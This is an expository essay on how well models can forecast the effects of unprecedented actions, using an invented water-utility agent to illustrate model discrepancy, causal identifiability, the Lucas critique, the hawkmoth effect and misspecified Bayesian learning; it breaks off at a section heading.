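# How far models can predict the effects of unprecedented actions

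## What it means to forecast an action nobody has taken

Forecasting an unprecedented action means predicting its effects without a record of the same kind of action in comparable conditions. Engineers do this before they switch on a new kind of machine, governments do it before they introduce a new kind of tax, and planning software does it whenever it evaluates a move that its data do not cover. All of them depend on a model, which is any representation that a human or artificial agent uses to compute an action's effects. Equations, simulations, neural networks, and a person's mental picture of the world all count as models.

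Several fields have run into this problem and use different terms to discuss it. Economists write about evaluating a policy *ex ante*, engineers about model discrepancy, and AI researchers about negative side effects. The forecasts can be badly wrong. The hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, when its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

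### A water utility and an untried additive

In an invented case, a town's water utility has put a control agent in charge of its network. The agent is a program that sets the pumps, valves and chemical dosing. The old iron mains are corroding, and the water sometimes runs brown. The agent tackles the problem in five steps.

1. It lists the actions open to it: flush the mains, change the acidity, do nothing, or dose the water with a new corrosion inhibitor. No utility with comparable pipes and water has ever used this additive.
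2. It runs each action through its simulation of the network, which computes how water moves through every pipe and how dissolved substances mix and break down on the way.
3. It reads off the consequences. For the additive, the highest concentration at any tap over a simulated year comes to a fifth of the level that toxicologists consider harmful.
4. It concludes that the additive is safe.
5. It opens the dosing valve.

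Suppose the agent has finished step 4 and the valve is still shut. Opening it would be an intervention, an action that sets some part of a system rather than only observing it. The difference matters because the engineers fitted the simulation to ten years of sensor readings, during which nobody dosed the network with this substance. Epidemiologists have the same problem with outbreak forecasts. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes a forecast as a conditional extrapolation, which carries observed trends forward under the model's assumptions. A model can do this accurately for the next few weeks even if its structural assumptions are wrong. To adjust the forecast for a new intervention, the modeller needs further assumptions about how it changes transmission and behaviour, and often nobody has stated these assumptions or has the data to determine them.

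The agent uses a safety analysis to conclude from its simulation runs that an action is "safe". A safety analysis is the argument, including its models and calculations, that an action will not cause unacceptable harm. The analysis also depends on someone deciding which harms to look for and how much of each is tolerable, and those choices can be wrong even if every computed number is right. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. It may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people on the pavement. If the car optimises travel time, driving fast is its best choice, because nothing in its model marks the splash as undesirable. Similarly, the utility's agent checks for toxicity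 at the tap, but not for whether the additive makes the water taste of metal.

### What can be wrong with the model

A little notation helps here. Let $a$ be an action and $y(a)$ the outcome that the utility would measure if it took that action. Then

$$y(a) = f(a, \theta) + \delta(a) + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model (a decay rate, the roughness of a pipe), and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The term $\delta(a)$ is the gap that remains even with the best possible $\theta$. Engineers call it model discrepancy, and *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) traces it to simplifying assumptions, incomplete physics and numerical approximation.

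Parameter error means that the model has the right form but a wrong number in it. For example, the utility's engineers might have taken the additive's decay rate from a warm laboratory, when it breaks down half as fast in a cold main. This kind of mistake can be serious. Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Structural models for policy-making* that economists who evaluate a policy in advance usually treat estimated values as if they were the true ones. When the team carried the uncertainty in those estimates through a well-known model of how people invest in schooling and work experience, they found considerable uncertainty in the model's predictions of a policy's effects.

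A structural error is a mistake in the model's form, such as a missing cause, a wrong equation or a misplaced boundary. Suppose the simulation treats the pipe walls as inert, but the additive actually loosens the mineral crust inside the old mains and releases the metals in it. The error $\delta(a)$ is close to zero for everything the utility has done so far, because none of it disturbed the crust. The simulation can therefore fit ten years of data very well even though $\delta(a)$ is large for the additive.

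More data can correct parameter error but not structural error. *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy* (2023) describes this difference in a study of models of ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell membrane. If the model has the right form and some regularity conditions hold, enough observations bring the estimates as close to the true parameters as one likes. If the form is wrong, the estimates can depend heavily on which experiment the modeller fitted them to. Each set of estimates may fit its own experiment reasonably well, yet the sets may give vastly different predictions for an experiment that nobody has run. The line between the two errors is a bit blurred. In one of the study's test cases, the researchers fix one parameter at an incorrect value and fit only the others, so the error in the fixed parameter behaves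 like a structural error.

People also make structural errors knowingly. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, mention that geochemists commonly treat minerals as chemically pure because they lack data on mixtures, even when they know this is somewhat false. An engineer who leaves out wall reactions to keep the simulation fast also knows about the error, and can at least widen the safety margin to allow for it.

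An unknown unknown leaves no such option, because the analyst has not thought of the possibility and the model therefore assigns it no probability. For example, the additive might feed a bacterium that nobody at the utility has heard of. Saisubramanian and her colleagues describe a real case that looks like an unknown unknown, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea treated the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and locked into it. The problem emerged only after the product reached homes in Asia.

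Error bars can miss errors in a model's structure. One common way to produce them, which *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (2020) describes for policy studies, is to draw a random set of parameters consistent with past data, simulate forward, and repeat until the runs form a range of plausible outcomes. The paper notes that this range is valid only if the model is correctly specified. The utility's agent could do a thousand runs with a thousand different decay rates, but the pipe walls would be inert in every run, and the results would cluster below the toxic limit.

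*Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) used synthetic data, for which the right answer was known, to study models of the electrical activity of heart cells. It found that an imperfect model form can produce spuriously certain parameters and overconfident, wrong predictions. The paper also tested a range of fitting methods that allow for discrepancy, the mismatch between the model and the process that generated the data. These methods represented the uncertainty better, but each still gave too narrow a range in some parts of the test protocols, and in some cases ignoring discrepancy gave the best predictions.

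*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* describes two warning signs of structural error. Either the differences between data and model form a smooth pattern instead of scatter, or the predictions get worse under conditions outside the fitted data. Checking for the second sign requires measurements from the new conditions, which don't exist before an unprecedented action. Only the first sign can be checked beforehand, using existing data, and in the utility's case those differences would show no pattern.

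### Degrees of novelty

An action can be unprecedented in one place or everywhere. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, distinguish several tasks that people group together as policy evaluation. One is to measure what a past intervention did where it took place. Another is to forecast what the same intervention would do somewhere else. The task they call truly ambitious is to forecast the effects of an intervention that nobody has ever implemented, and they say this problem is what motivated economists to build causal models.

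For the water utility it is worth cutting a little finer:

- A known action at a new strength: twice the highest chlorine dose on record. The forecast relies on the relation between dose and effect continuing beyond the data, with no threshold in between.
- A new combination of known actions: two familiar treatments on the same day for the first time. Here the agent has to assume that they do not interact, or know how they do.
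- A known action in a new setting: a treatment with a good history in plastic pipes, now in iron ones. The agent has to know which features of the old setting made the treatment work.
- A new kind of action: the additive. With no direct record at all, the whole forecast rests on the mechanisms in the model.

This order of difficulty is only approximate. A large enough jump in strength can produce new kinds of effects, as American planners found with Ivy Mike, the hydrogen-bomb test of November 1952. The largest shot in the previous year's test series had yielded 225 kilotons, and the designers expected about 10,000 from Mike. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) recounts that a bomb of that size raised entirely new classes of problem. The planners had to consider whether the blast might set off an undersea landslide and a tsunami, and whether fine particles high in the atmosphere might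 cool the whole Earth.

It may still be possible to forecast a new action, because its parts can be familiar even when the whole is new. Heckman and Pinto's account of causality relies on what economists call autonomy or invariance, meaning that a relation stays the same when someone changes its inputs. An analyst can estimate such stable relations from old data and combine them in a new arrangement. Heckman and Pinto cite Daniel McFadden's forecast, in the 1970s, of demand for a transport system that the San Francisco Bay area did not yet have. They also quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that there is a problem of knowledge only because the future differs from the past, and that it can be solved only to the extent that the future resembles the past. In the water network, the flow equations will almost certainly hold with the additive in the pipes, but the chemistry at the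 pipe wall may change, and the agent's simulation has no equation for that chemistry.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

Before it opens the valve, the agent has to work out how far it can trust the forecast and whether it needs someone else to check its analysis. The first answer doesn't settle the second. If the forecast is poor, a check might still be useless because the checker learned from the same textbooks and also thinks of pipe walls as inert. A check might be worthwhile even if the forecast is rather good, because nobody can take the additive back out of the people who drank it.

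In an external review, someone who did not produce the safety analysis and does not depend on its author examines it before the action. For the utility, the reviewer could be a corrosion chemist from another company who goes through the agent's file. Something close to this happened before Ivy Mike. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a meeting in Chicago in September 1952, where the scientific leaders of the test discussed the tsunami risk with oceanographers from the Scripps Institution and engineers from Harvard and the Army. The Scripps scientists reasoned from the size of natural undersea slides near the atolls. If a landslide did occur, they wrote, a destructive tsunami "can by no means be ruled out". The group as a whole thought a landslide too unlikely to justify major changes to the test, and advised precautions and, if necessary, warnings to populated areas. No damaging wave came, which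 is what one would expect if the scientists judged the risk correctly, but it would also have been the most likely outcome if the true chance of a wave had been one in ten.

A case history like this one can show in detail how an analysis came about, what the people involved considered, and how things went wrong when they did, but not how often forecasts fail. A collection of cases probably overstates that rate, because historians write more about disasters than about uneventful first attempts.

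A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often real systems meet them. Oreskes and her colleagues argue that strict verification is possible only in a closed system such as logic or mathematics. A groundwater model is never closed, because it needs inputs that nobody knows completely, such as the porosity of rock.

A controlled test, in which someone writes down a forecast, takes the action and measures the result, is the nearest thing to a direct check of whether such forecasts can be trusted. Enough of these tests give a success rate. But someone has to be willing to take the action, so the actions tested tend to be mild ones. Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe a related dispute in economics. Evaluations of an existing programme use actual variation, for instance between people with and without it. Economists who build explicit models of behaviour object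 that methods relying only on such variation cannot predict a programme's effects before it starts.

A test also stops being good evidence for a model if the modellers then adjust the model to fit the results. Oreskes and her colleagues describe a practice among hydrologists of tuning a model on half the data and "verifying" it on the other half. Typically the model fits the second half badly, so the modellers tune it again, using the test data for further calibration.

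Long-run records count the outcomes of many actions, including those nobody wrote a book about, so they can supply the failure rate that case histories lack. To use such a record, the agent has to decide which class its action belongs to. The additive is a new water treatment, a new industrial chemical, and a first-time change to a network of old iron pipes. Each of those classes could have a different failure rate, and the agent can't tell from the counts alone which rate applies.

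## Why past data can leave the effect of a new action undetermined

Suppose a water utility's logs show more complaints about brown water on days when there is a lot of chlorine in the mains. The utility can use the chlorine reading to predict complaints, but adding chlorine wouldn't necessarily cause more of them. Operators may raise the dose in hot weather, and hot weather may also loosen rust in the pipes, so complaints could rise with chlorine levels even if the chlorine didn't cause them.

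### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses notation that distinguishes these two questions. $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ is the share of cases with $Y=1$ among those where $X$ happened to be 1. $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is the share that would have $Y=1$ if someone set $X$ to 1 in every case. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines the second quantity using a model in which each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and some background factors. To compute the effect of $do(X=1)$, the analyst replaces the equation for $X$ with $X=1$ and leaves every other equation unchanged.

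The smallest example has two variables that always agree in the data, each being 1 half the time. At least two models fit this perfectly:

- $X$ causes $Y$: a fair coin decides $X$, and $Y$ copies $X$.
- A hidden cause drives both: a fair coin that nobody records decides $U$, and $X$ and $Y$ each copy $U$.

Suppose someone sets $X$ to 1. In the first model, $Y$ still copies $X$, so $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 1$. In the second, $Y$ still copies the hidden coin, so this probability is 1/2.

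More data of the same kind won't help distinguish the two models, because each possible record has the same probability under both. An analyst who starts out 90% confident that $X$ causes $Y$ will still be 90% confident after a million observations. Averaging over the two models gives a 0.95 probability that $Y$ will be 1 if $X$ is set to 1, when the right answer is either 1 or 0.5. Setting $X$ to 1 ten times would almost settle the matter, but it requires taking the action whose effect the analyst wanted to know beforehand. With a hidden cause, all ten $Y$s would be 1 only once in 1,024 attempts.

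The data do narrow the answer somewhat. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, build on older work that extracts bounds from data without any experiment. In cases where $X$ was 1 anyway, the record already shows what $Y$ does when $X$ is 1, assuming it makes no difference how $X$ came to have that value. The remaining cases could go either way. So

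$$P(X=1, Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) \;\le\; P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X \neq 1).$$

In the example, the bounds are 0.5 and 1, and each of the two models gives one of them. The width of the interval is $P(X \neq 1)$, the share of the record in which $X$ had a value other than 1. For an unprecedented action, that share is 1, so the bounds are 0 and 1. Without assumptions about how the system works, the record therefore puts no limit on the effect.

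### Beyond the tested range

Experiments get rid of the hidden-cause problem, but only for the values that someone tested. Suppose the utility runs a proper trial of a familiar treatment, with doses chosen at random between 0 and 4 milligrams per litre. Dissolved metal in the water rises by 2 micrograms per litre for each milligram of the dose. Two curves fit equally well:

$$m_1(d) = 2d, \qquad m_2(d) = \begin{cases} 2d & \text{if } d \le 4 \\ 2d + 10(d-4) & \text{if } d > 4 \end{cases}$$

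Both curves fit the results at the tested doses, but at 8 milligrams the first gives 16 micrograms and the second gives 56. The second would be right if a protective film on the pipe wall began to dissolve just above the highest tested dose. Repeating the trial a thousand times at the old doses would measure the slope very precisely but would not show which curve is right at 8 milligrams.

Two smooth curves can also fit the same past data almost equally well and diverge outside its range. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, prove that infinitely many polynomials with large coefficients stay within any chosen distance of zero between 0 and 1. Adding one of these to a curve fitted on that range would hardly change the fit, but the added term becomes huge far enough outside the range. Two equations they examine differ by at most 0.005 between 0 and 1, but by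 12 at $x=3$.

The trial data can't justify choosing the straight line at 8 milligrams, though most people would choose it and would often be right. A chemist could learn more about the effect at that dose from knowing when the film dissolves than from any number of extra trials below 4 milligrams.

### When people react to the policy

If the system contains people, they may change their behaviour because of the action. The economist Robert Lucas based his critique of policy forecasting on this point. The large economic models of his day implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that these models forecast well in the short term, but that their simulations could, in principle, provide no useful information about the consequences of alternative policies.

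The models had the form $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$, where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes the policy, $e$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by changing $x$ while keeping $F$ and $\theta$ fixed. But $F$ and $\theta$ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on their expectations. A new policy gives them reason to change those expectations, so $F$ and $\theta$ change too. For instance, once firms and workers see that higher inflation is permanent, they will build it into prices and wages, and the gain in employment from higher inflation disappears.

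Lucas works through several cases, of which consumption is the easiest. Suppose people spend a fraction $k$ of what they regard as their permanent income $y_p$, and their actual income is $y_p$ plus a temporary part $v$ that is unrelated to it. An economist who regresses spending on actual income will find that people spend this share of each extra pound:

$$k \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_p) + \mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

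Suppose, for illustration, that $k$ is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, so that the estimate is 0.45. The government considers a tax cut worth £100 per household, and the regression predicts £45 of extra spending. Households will spend £90 more a year if they believe the cut is permanent, and hardly any more if they believe it is a one-off. The estimate of 0.45 described the past correctly, but it is wrong for both policies.

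Lucas also explained why a good forecasting record is poor evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new action. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors, which works well if the parameters drift slowly. In a model with such drift, short-term forecast errors can be small even though the variance is infinite in the long run.

His argument shows that the relations can shift, but how far they shift is an empirical question. Keynesian economists tried to test whether changes in policy and behaviour explained the combination of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and generally attributed it to other causes. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* responds to the problem by describing a way to simulate a policy in an existing model while letting expectations adjust to it, and applies this to two American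 models. The method assumes that people form their expectations rationally. That assumption may also be wrong, but it is explicit, so economists can debate it.

### Small errors in nonlinear models

The utility's agent might hope that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct forecasts. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, constructed a case where this fails. A forecaster wants to predict the density of fish in a pond, as a fraction $r$ of the most that the pond can hold. He uses the logistic map, which gives next week's density from this week's:

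$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

The fish actually follow a slightly different equation:

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\, r_t\left(1 - 2r_t^2 + r_t^3\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two equations differ by at most 0.005 after one step from any density between 0 and 1, but the difference grows over repeated steps. If both start from a density of 0.2, they give 0.640 and 0.635 after one week, 0.822 and 0.790 after four, and 0.402 and 0.931 after eight.

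This looks like the butterfly effect, where a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Forecasters can deal with that by running the model from many slightly different starting states and reporting probabilities. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues warn in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting* that this doesn't help if the equation is wrong. In the pond experiment, Frigg's team ran 1,024 starting points through both equations. The results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they were almost completely separate, so the forecaster was confidently predicting densities that didn't occur. When the team repeated this with 2,048 different starting distributions, the forecaster's eight-week probabilities were about right in a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were roughly as bad as in the first run.

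Even the four-week forecasts were worse than they looked. In a simulation, 2,048 casinos each started with £1 million and used the forecasts to set their odds. The gamblers had no extra information and bet on everything in a given range of odds. Most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about 40.

Frigg and his co-authors call this the hawkmoth effect. They argue that it threatens nonlinear models in general, and that anyone predicting with such a model should first show that it is structurally stable, which roughly means that a small change in the equation changes its trajectories only a little. They concede that they know of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts will diverge when a system lacks this property.

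Several philosophers think the general claim goes too far. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an argument by analogy from the pond, and point to features of climate modelling that weaken the analogy. Nabergall and colleagues criticise the mathematics. Structural stability is a very strict condition, because every sufficiently close neighbour of an equation must behave in essentially the same way. One neighbour that behaves differently is enough to break it, even if the difference is tiny. A model could therefore be structurally unstable and slightly wrong, and still predict very well for a very long time, as models of the solar system do. The stability theorems also apply only to maps that can be run backwards. They don't cover the fish equation, a logistic map, because it sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84.

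They also deny that the two pond equations are close in any useful sense. Any bounded function can be added to the forecaster's equation, in a small enough amount, while keeping the one-week error below any chosen limit. So many equations are close in this sense that some are bound to behave very differently from the forecaster's, but this doesn't show that modellers typically make mistakes of that kind.

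These objections seem to me to defeat the general claim, though the pond remains a valid example of what can happen.

Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error sometimes matters most. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European weather model predicted the landfall very accurately, while the American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They advise examining the evidence case by case. Weather forecasters can do this because they get a result every day, but an agent considering an untried action has no past results for it. The agent can run several models with different structures and treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement is weak evidence if the models all leave out the same cause.

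### Assumptions that license a forecast

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list threats to a result, which makes them look prudent, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would hold in a new setting. Stating an assumption invites criticism, but it also lets researchers work out which conclusions follow from it.

An effect is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on the effect. In the $X$–$Y$ example, the effect is not identifiable, because two models agree on the data but disagree about $do(X=1)$. If the analyst can rule out a hidden common cause and knows that $Y$ comes later than $X$, only the first model remains and the answer is 1. For larger problems, the analyst draws the assumptions as a diagram of arrows between variables, then uses three rules, known as the do-calculus,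 to try to convert expressions that contain $do$ into ones that can be estimated from ordinary data. The calculus is complete, meaning that if no sequence of these steps removes the $do$, no formula exists without further assumptions.

A known mechanism can even license a forecast for a new kind of action. Suppose that the utility's additive affects corrosion only by changing the acidity of the water. A laboratory can measure what the additive does to acidity, and utilities have plenty of experience with changing acidity by other means. Then

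$$P(\text{corrosion} \mid do(\text{additive})) = \sum_a P(\text{acidity}=a \mid do(\text{additive}))\; P(\text{corrosion} \mid do(\text{acidity}=a)).$$

This calculation is possible even if nobody has ever put the additive into a network, but it assumes that the additive acts only through the routes included. If the additive also loosens the mineral crust in the old mains, the calculation omits the route that causes the damage.

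If someone has tried the action elsewhere, the question is whether an effect measured by experiment in one population carries over to another where only observation is possible. Pearl and Bareinboim call this transportability. In the simplest case, the analyst reweights the result to match the new population. Suppose a treatment clears brown water in 90% of newer mains and 40% of older ones. In the trial town, 80% of the mains were newer, so the treatment worked in 80% of all mains. In the utility's network, only 25% are newer, so the forecast is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.4$, or 52.5%. This forecast is valid if the two networks don't differ in anything else that affects the result.

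For harder cases, Pearl and Bareinboim mark the suspected differences between the populations on the causal diagram and use the do-calculus to decide whether a valid transfer formula exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) extends this method to any such diagram, and some diagrams allow no transfer. Someone who knows about pipes still has to draw the diagram. Transport also requires an experiment, so it can help with a treatment tested in one town and proposed for another, but not with an additive that nobody has used.

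### What adapting to change requires

Some AI systems adapt to changes in their environment without being given a causal diagram. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well enough must have learned the equivalent of such a diagram. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone may first change the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its values, and the agent is told what the change is. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best achievable.

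If the agent has zero regret under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities for everything that influences the payoff. This holds for almost all environments in which the best choice depends on the environment. The exceptions occur only when the numbers are finely tuned, for example so that a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

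The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the $X$–$Y$ example, suppose an agent earns a point for guessing $Y$ correctly. Someone sets $X$ to 1 with probability $q$, and otherwise sets $Y$ to 0. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $Y$ is 1 with probability $q$, and a perfect agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 as $q$ passes one half. If there is a hidden cause instead, the probability is only $q/2$, so the agent never has a reason to switch. An observer could therefore work out from the guesses alone which model is right.

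Richens and Everitt also show that an imperfect agent with small regret must have an approximately correct causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with small regret.

Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the causal model undetermined, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt to all these changes. An overseer also can't assume that a particular agent meets the condition, since checking would mean testing it under a very large set of changes. The theorems don't cover decisions that affect the payoff by altering the environment, such as opening a dosing valve. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to extend them, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on such decisions.

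### Predicting an AI agent from its record

Sometimes the system to be predicted is an AI agent. Bellot and colleagues consider an overseer who has watched an agent's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. They generously assume that the agent picks the decision that is best according to its internal model, and that this model is exactly right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the original environment.

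In their example a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects recovery. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one of those levels. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that match the training data perfectly. Working through their equations gives these recovery rates:

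| | In training | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model and an AI with the second would behave identically in training, but the first would choose treatment 1 for the new patients and the second would choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an overseer can rule out a decision. In this example, the condition depends on the bounds from the $X$–$Y$ case. Blood pressure was at the relevant level in 40% of the training cases, so the data give no information about recovery at that level for the other 60%. With the second drug, the AI's model could predict a recovery rate anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the overseer can't rule out either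 treatment. If nearly all training patients had been at that level, the ranges would have been narrow and might not have overlapped.

The overseer can predict even less if the AI learns only that something about the environment has changed, and not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the overseer then can't rule out any decision, however long the record of past behaviour. The bounds tighten if the overseer observes the AI in several environments, knows the causal structure, or has data on the new patients. In a variant of the example, though, the hospital moves the AI to older patients and knows that 90% of them have the relevant blood pressure, up from 40% in training, and the bounds that Bellot and colleagues calculate still don't exclude either treatment.

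## Possibilities the model does not contain

Comparing two rival models of a pipe wall at least shows an analyst that they differ. An analyst who has thought of only one model can't make that comparison, and the rules of probability won't reveal that a rival is missing.

Suppose the water utility's agent lists three possible results of dosing the network with the new additive: the water clears (90%), nothing changes (7%), or the additive reaches a toxic concentration at some tap (3%). Because these probabilities add up to 100%, the agent leaves none for a fourth possibility, that the additive releases metals from the mineral crust in the old mains. Then a toxicologist shows that the additive is harmless at any dose the pumps can deliver. The agent deletes the third result and divides its 3% between the other two in proportion. It is now 92.8% confident that the water will clear, although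 the toxicologist's work had nothing to do with the crust.

Formally, the agent spreads its probability over a set of hypotheses. An unknown unknown is a hypothesis $H$ outside that set, so in effect $P(H)=0$. Evidence $E$ changes the agent's probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(H)=0$, Bayes' theorem gives $H$ a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that if a standard Bayesian agent thinks of a new hypothesis partway through an inquiry, its probability is zero and remains zero.

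Error bars can miss structural errors for the same reason. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that AI agents get no warning when their model of a task lacks a relevant variable. They add that decisive action can change the environment and remove the evidence that the model was wrong. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the first point follows from the arithmetic. Even an agent that plans for the worst case among its models has this problem, because the model it left out may predict a worse outcome than any it included.

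### Learning when the true model is missing

The standard guarantee that a Bayesian agent will learn the truth depends on realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the models the agent considers. If the agent gives the true hypothesis any positive probability at the start, its forecasts converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that no agent can count on meeting this condition, because no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory.

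A coin is enough to show what can happen otherwise. An agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% coin by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 790 \text{ to } 1.$$

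The agent is now 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, the odds would be about 630,000 to 1.

Its forecasts get worse too. At the start it gives the next toss a 55% chance of heads. After five heads in ten tosses its forecast is 50.2%, which is almost exactly right, but only because the weighted average of the two coins' probabilities happens to fall near 50%. After 100 tosses the forecast is 40%. If the agent offers odds it considers fair, paying a profit of £1.50 on each winning £1 bet on heads, a gambler who always bets on heads will gain 25p per toss on average.

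The 40% coin wins because it is the closer of the two false hypotheses. The relevant distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the hypothesis. It is 0.020 for the 40% coin and 0.087 for the 70% coin. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the same thing happens with much richer sets of hypotheses: the agent's probability gathers around those with the smallest divergence. But the divergence measures closeness on the kind of data the agent has been collecting, so the utility's closest model may still be a poor guide to the additive.

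The agent may also never settle on one hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the probability ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, but that this set can contain more than one and the agent's beliefs need not converge within it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, 40% heads and 60% heads, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten for heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of 58 to 1. If the tossing continues, the lead will keep changing sides, and the agent will keep switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

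The agent could detect the problem by calculating how unlikely the data would be if its favourite hypothesis were true. A coin with a 40% chance of heads would give 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses less than once in a billion attempts. This check requires results from the coin itself, so the utility, which has no results from the additive, cannot use it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

One remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to stay open-minded. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop the idea in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), using a food inspector as an example.

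An inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. If it does, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes and all five come out positive. The probability of this is $10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a careless one. If she began with equal odds, she should now think a careless kitchen is more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But five positives out of five would be very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she considers a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

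Suppose she had given a catch-all hypothesis a probability of 1% from the start. To update it, she would need its likelihood, which is the chance of five positive tests if something she hasn't thought of is going on. The answer depends almost entirely on what she assumes:

| Assumed chance of five positives under the catch-all | Probability of the catch-all after the tests |
|---|---|
| 1 (it always gives positives) | 98% |
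| 1/32 (all sequences of results are equally likely) | 66% |
| 1 in a million | less than 0.01% |

She has no basis for choosing a row, because the catch-all has no content from which anyone could derive a likelihood.

Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, and in one version of their method they write its prior as an unknown $\tau$ and its likelihood as an unknown $x$. These unknowns cancel when the inspector compares two explicit hypotheses, so she can calculate how many times more probable a careless kitchen is than a careful one, but not the probability that the kitchen is careless. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. An agent using their method forms beliefs only on the supposition that the truth is among the hypotheses it currently has.

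That may be good enough for comparing scientific theories, but the water utility needs the total probability of harm. If $p$ is the probability of harm according to the listed hypotheses and $x$ is now the probability of harm under the catch-all, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = (1-\tau)\,p + \tau x.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $\tau$ at 5%, the total could be anywhere from 0.095% to 5.1%. The upper figure is more than fifty times the lower one, and the agent can't use its simulation to tell which is closer to the truth.

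### Revising beliefs as awareness grows

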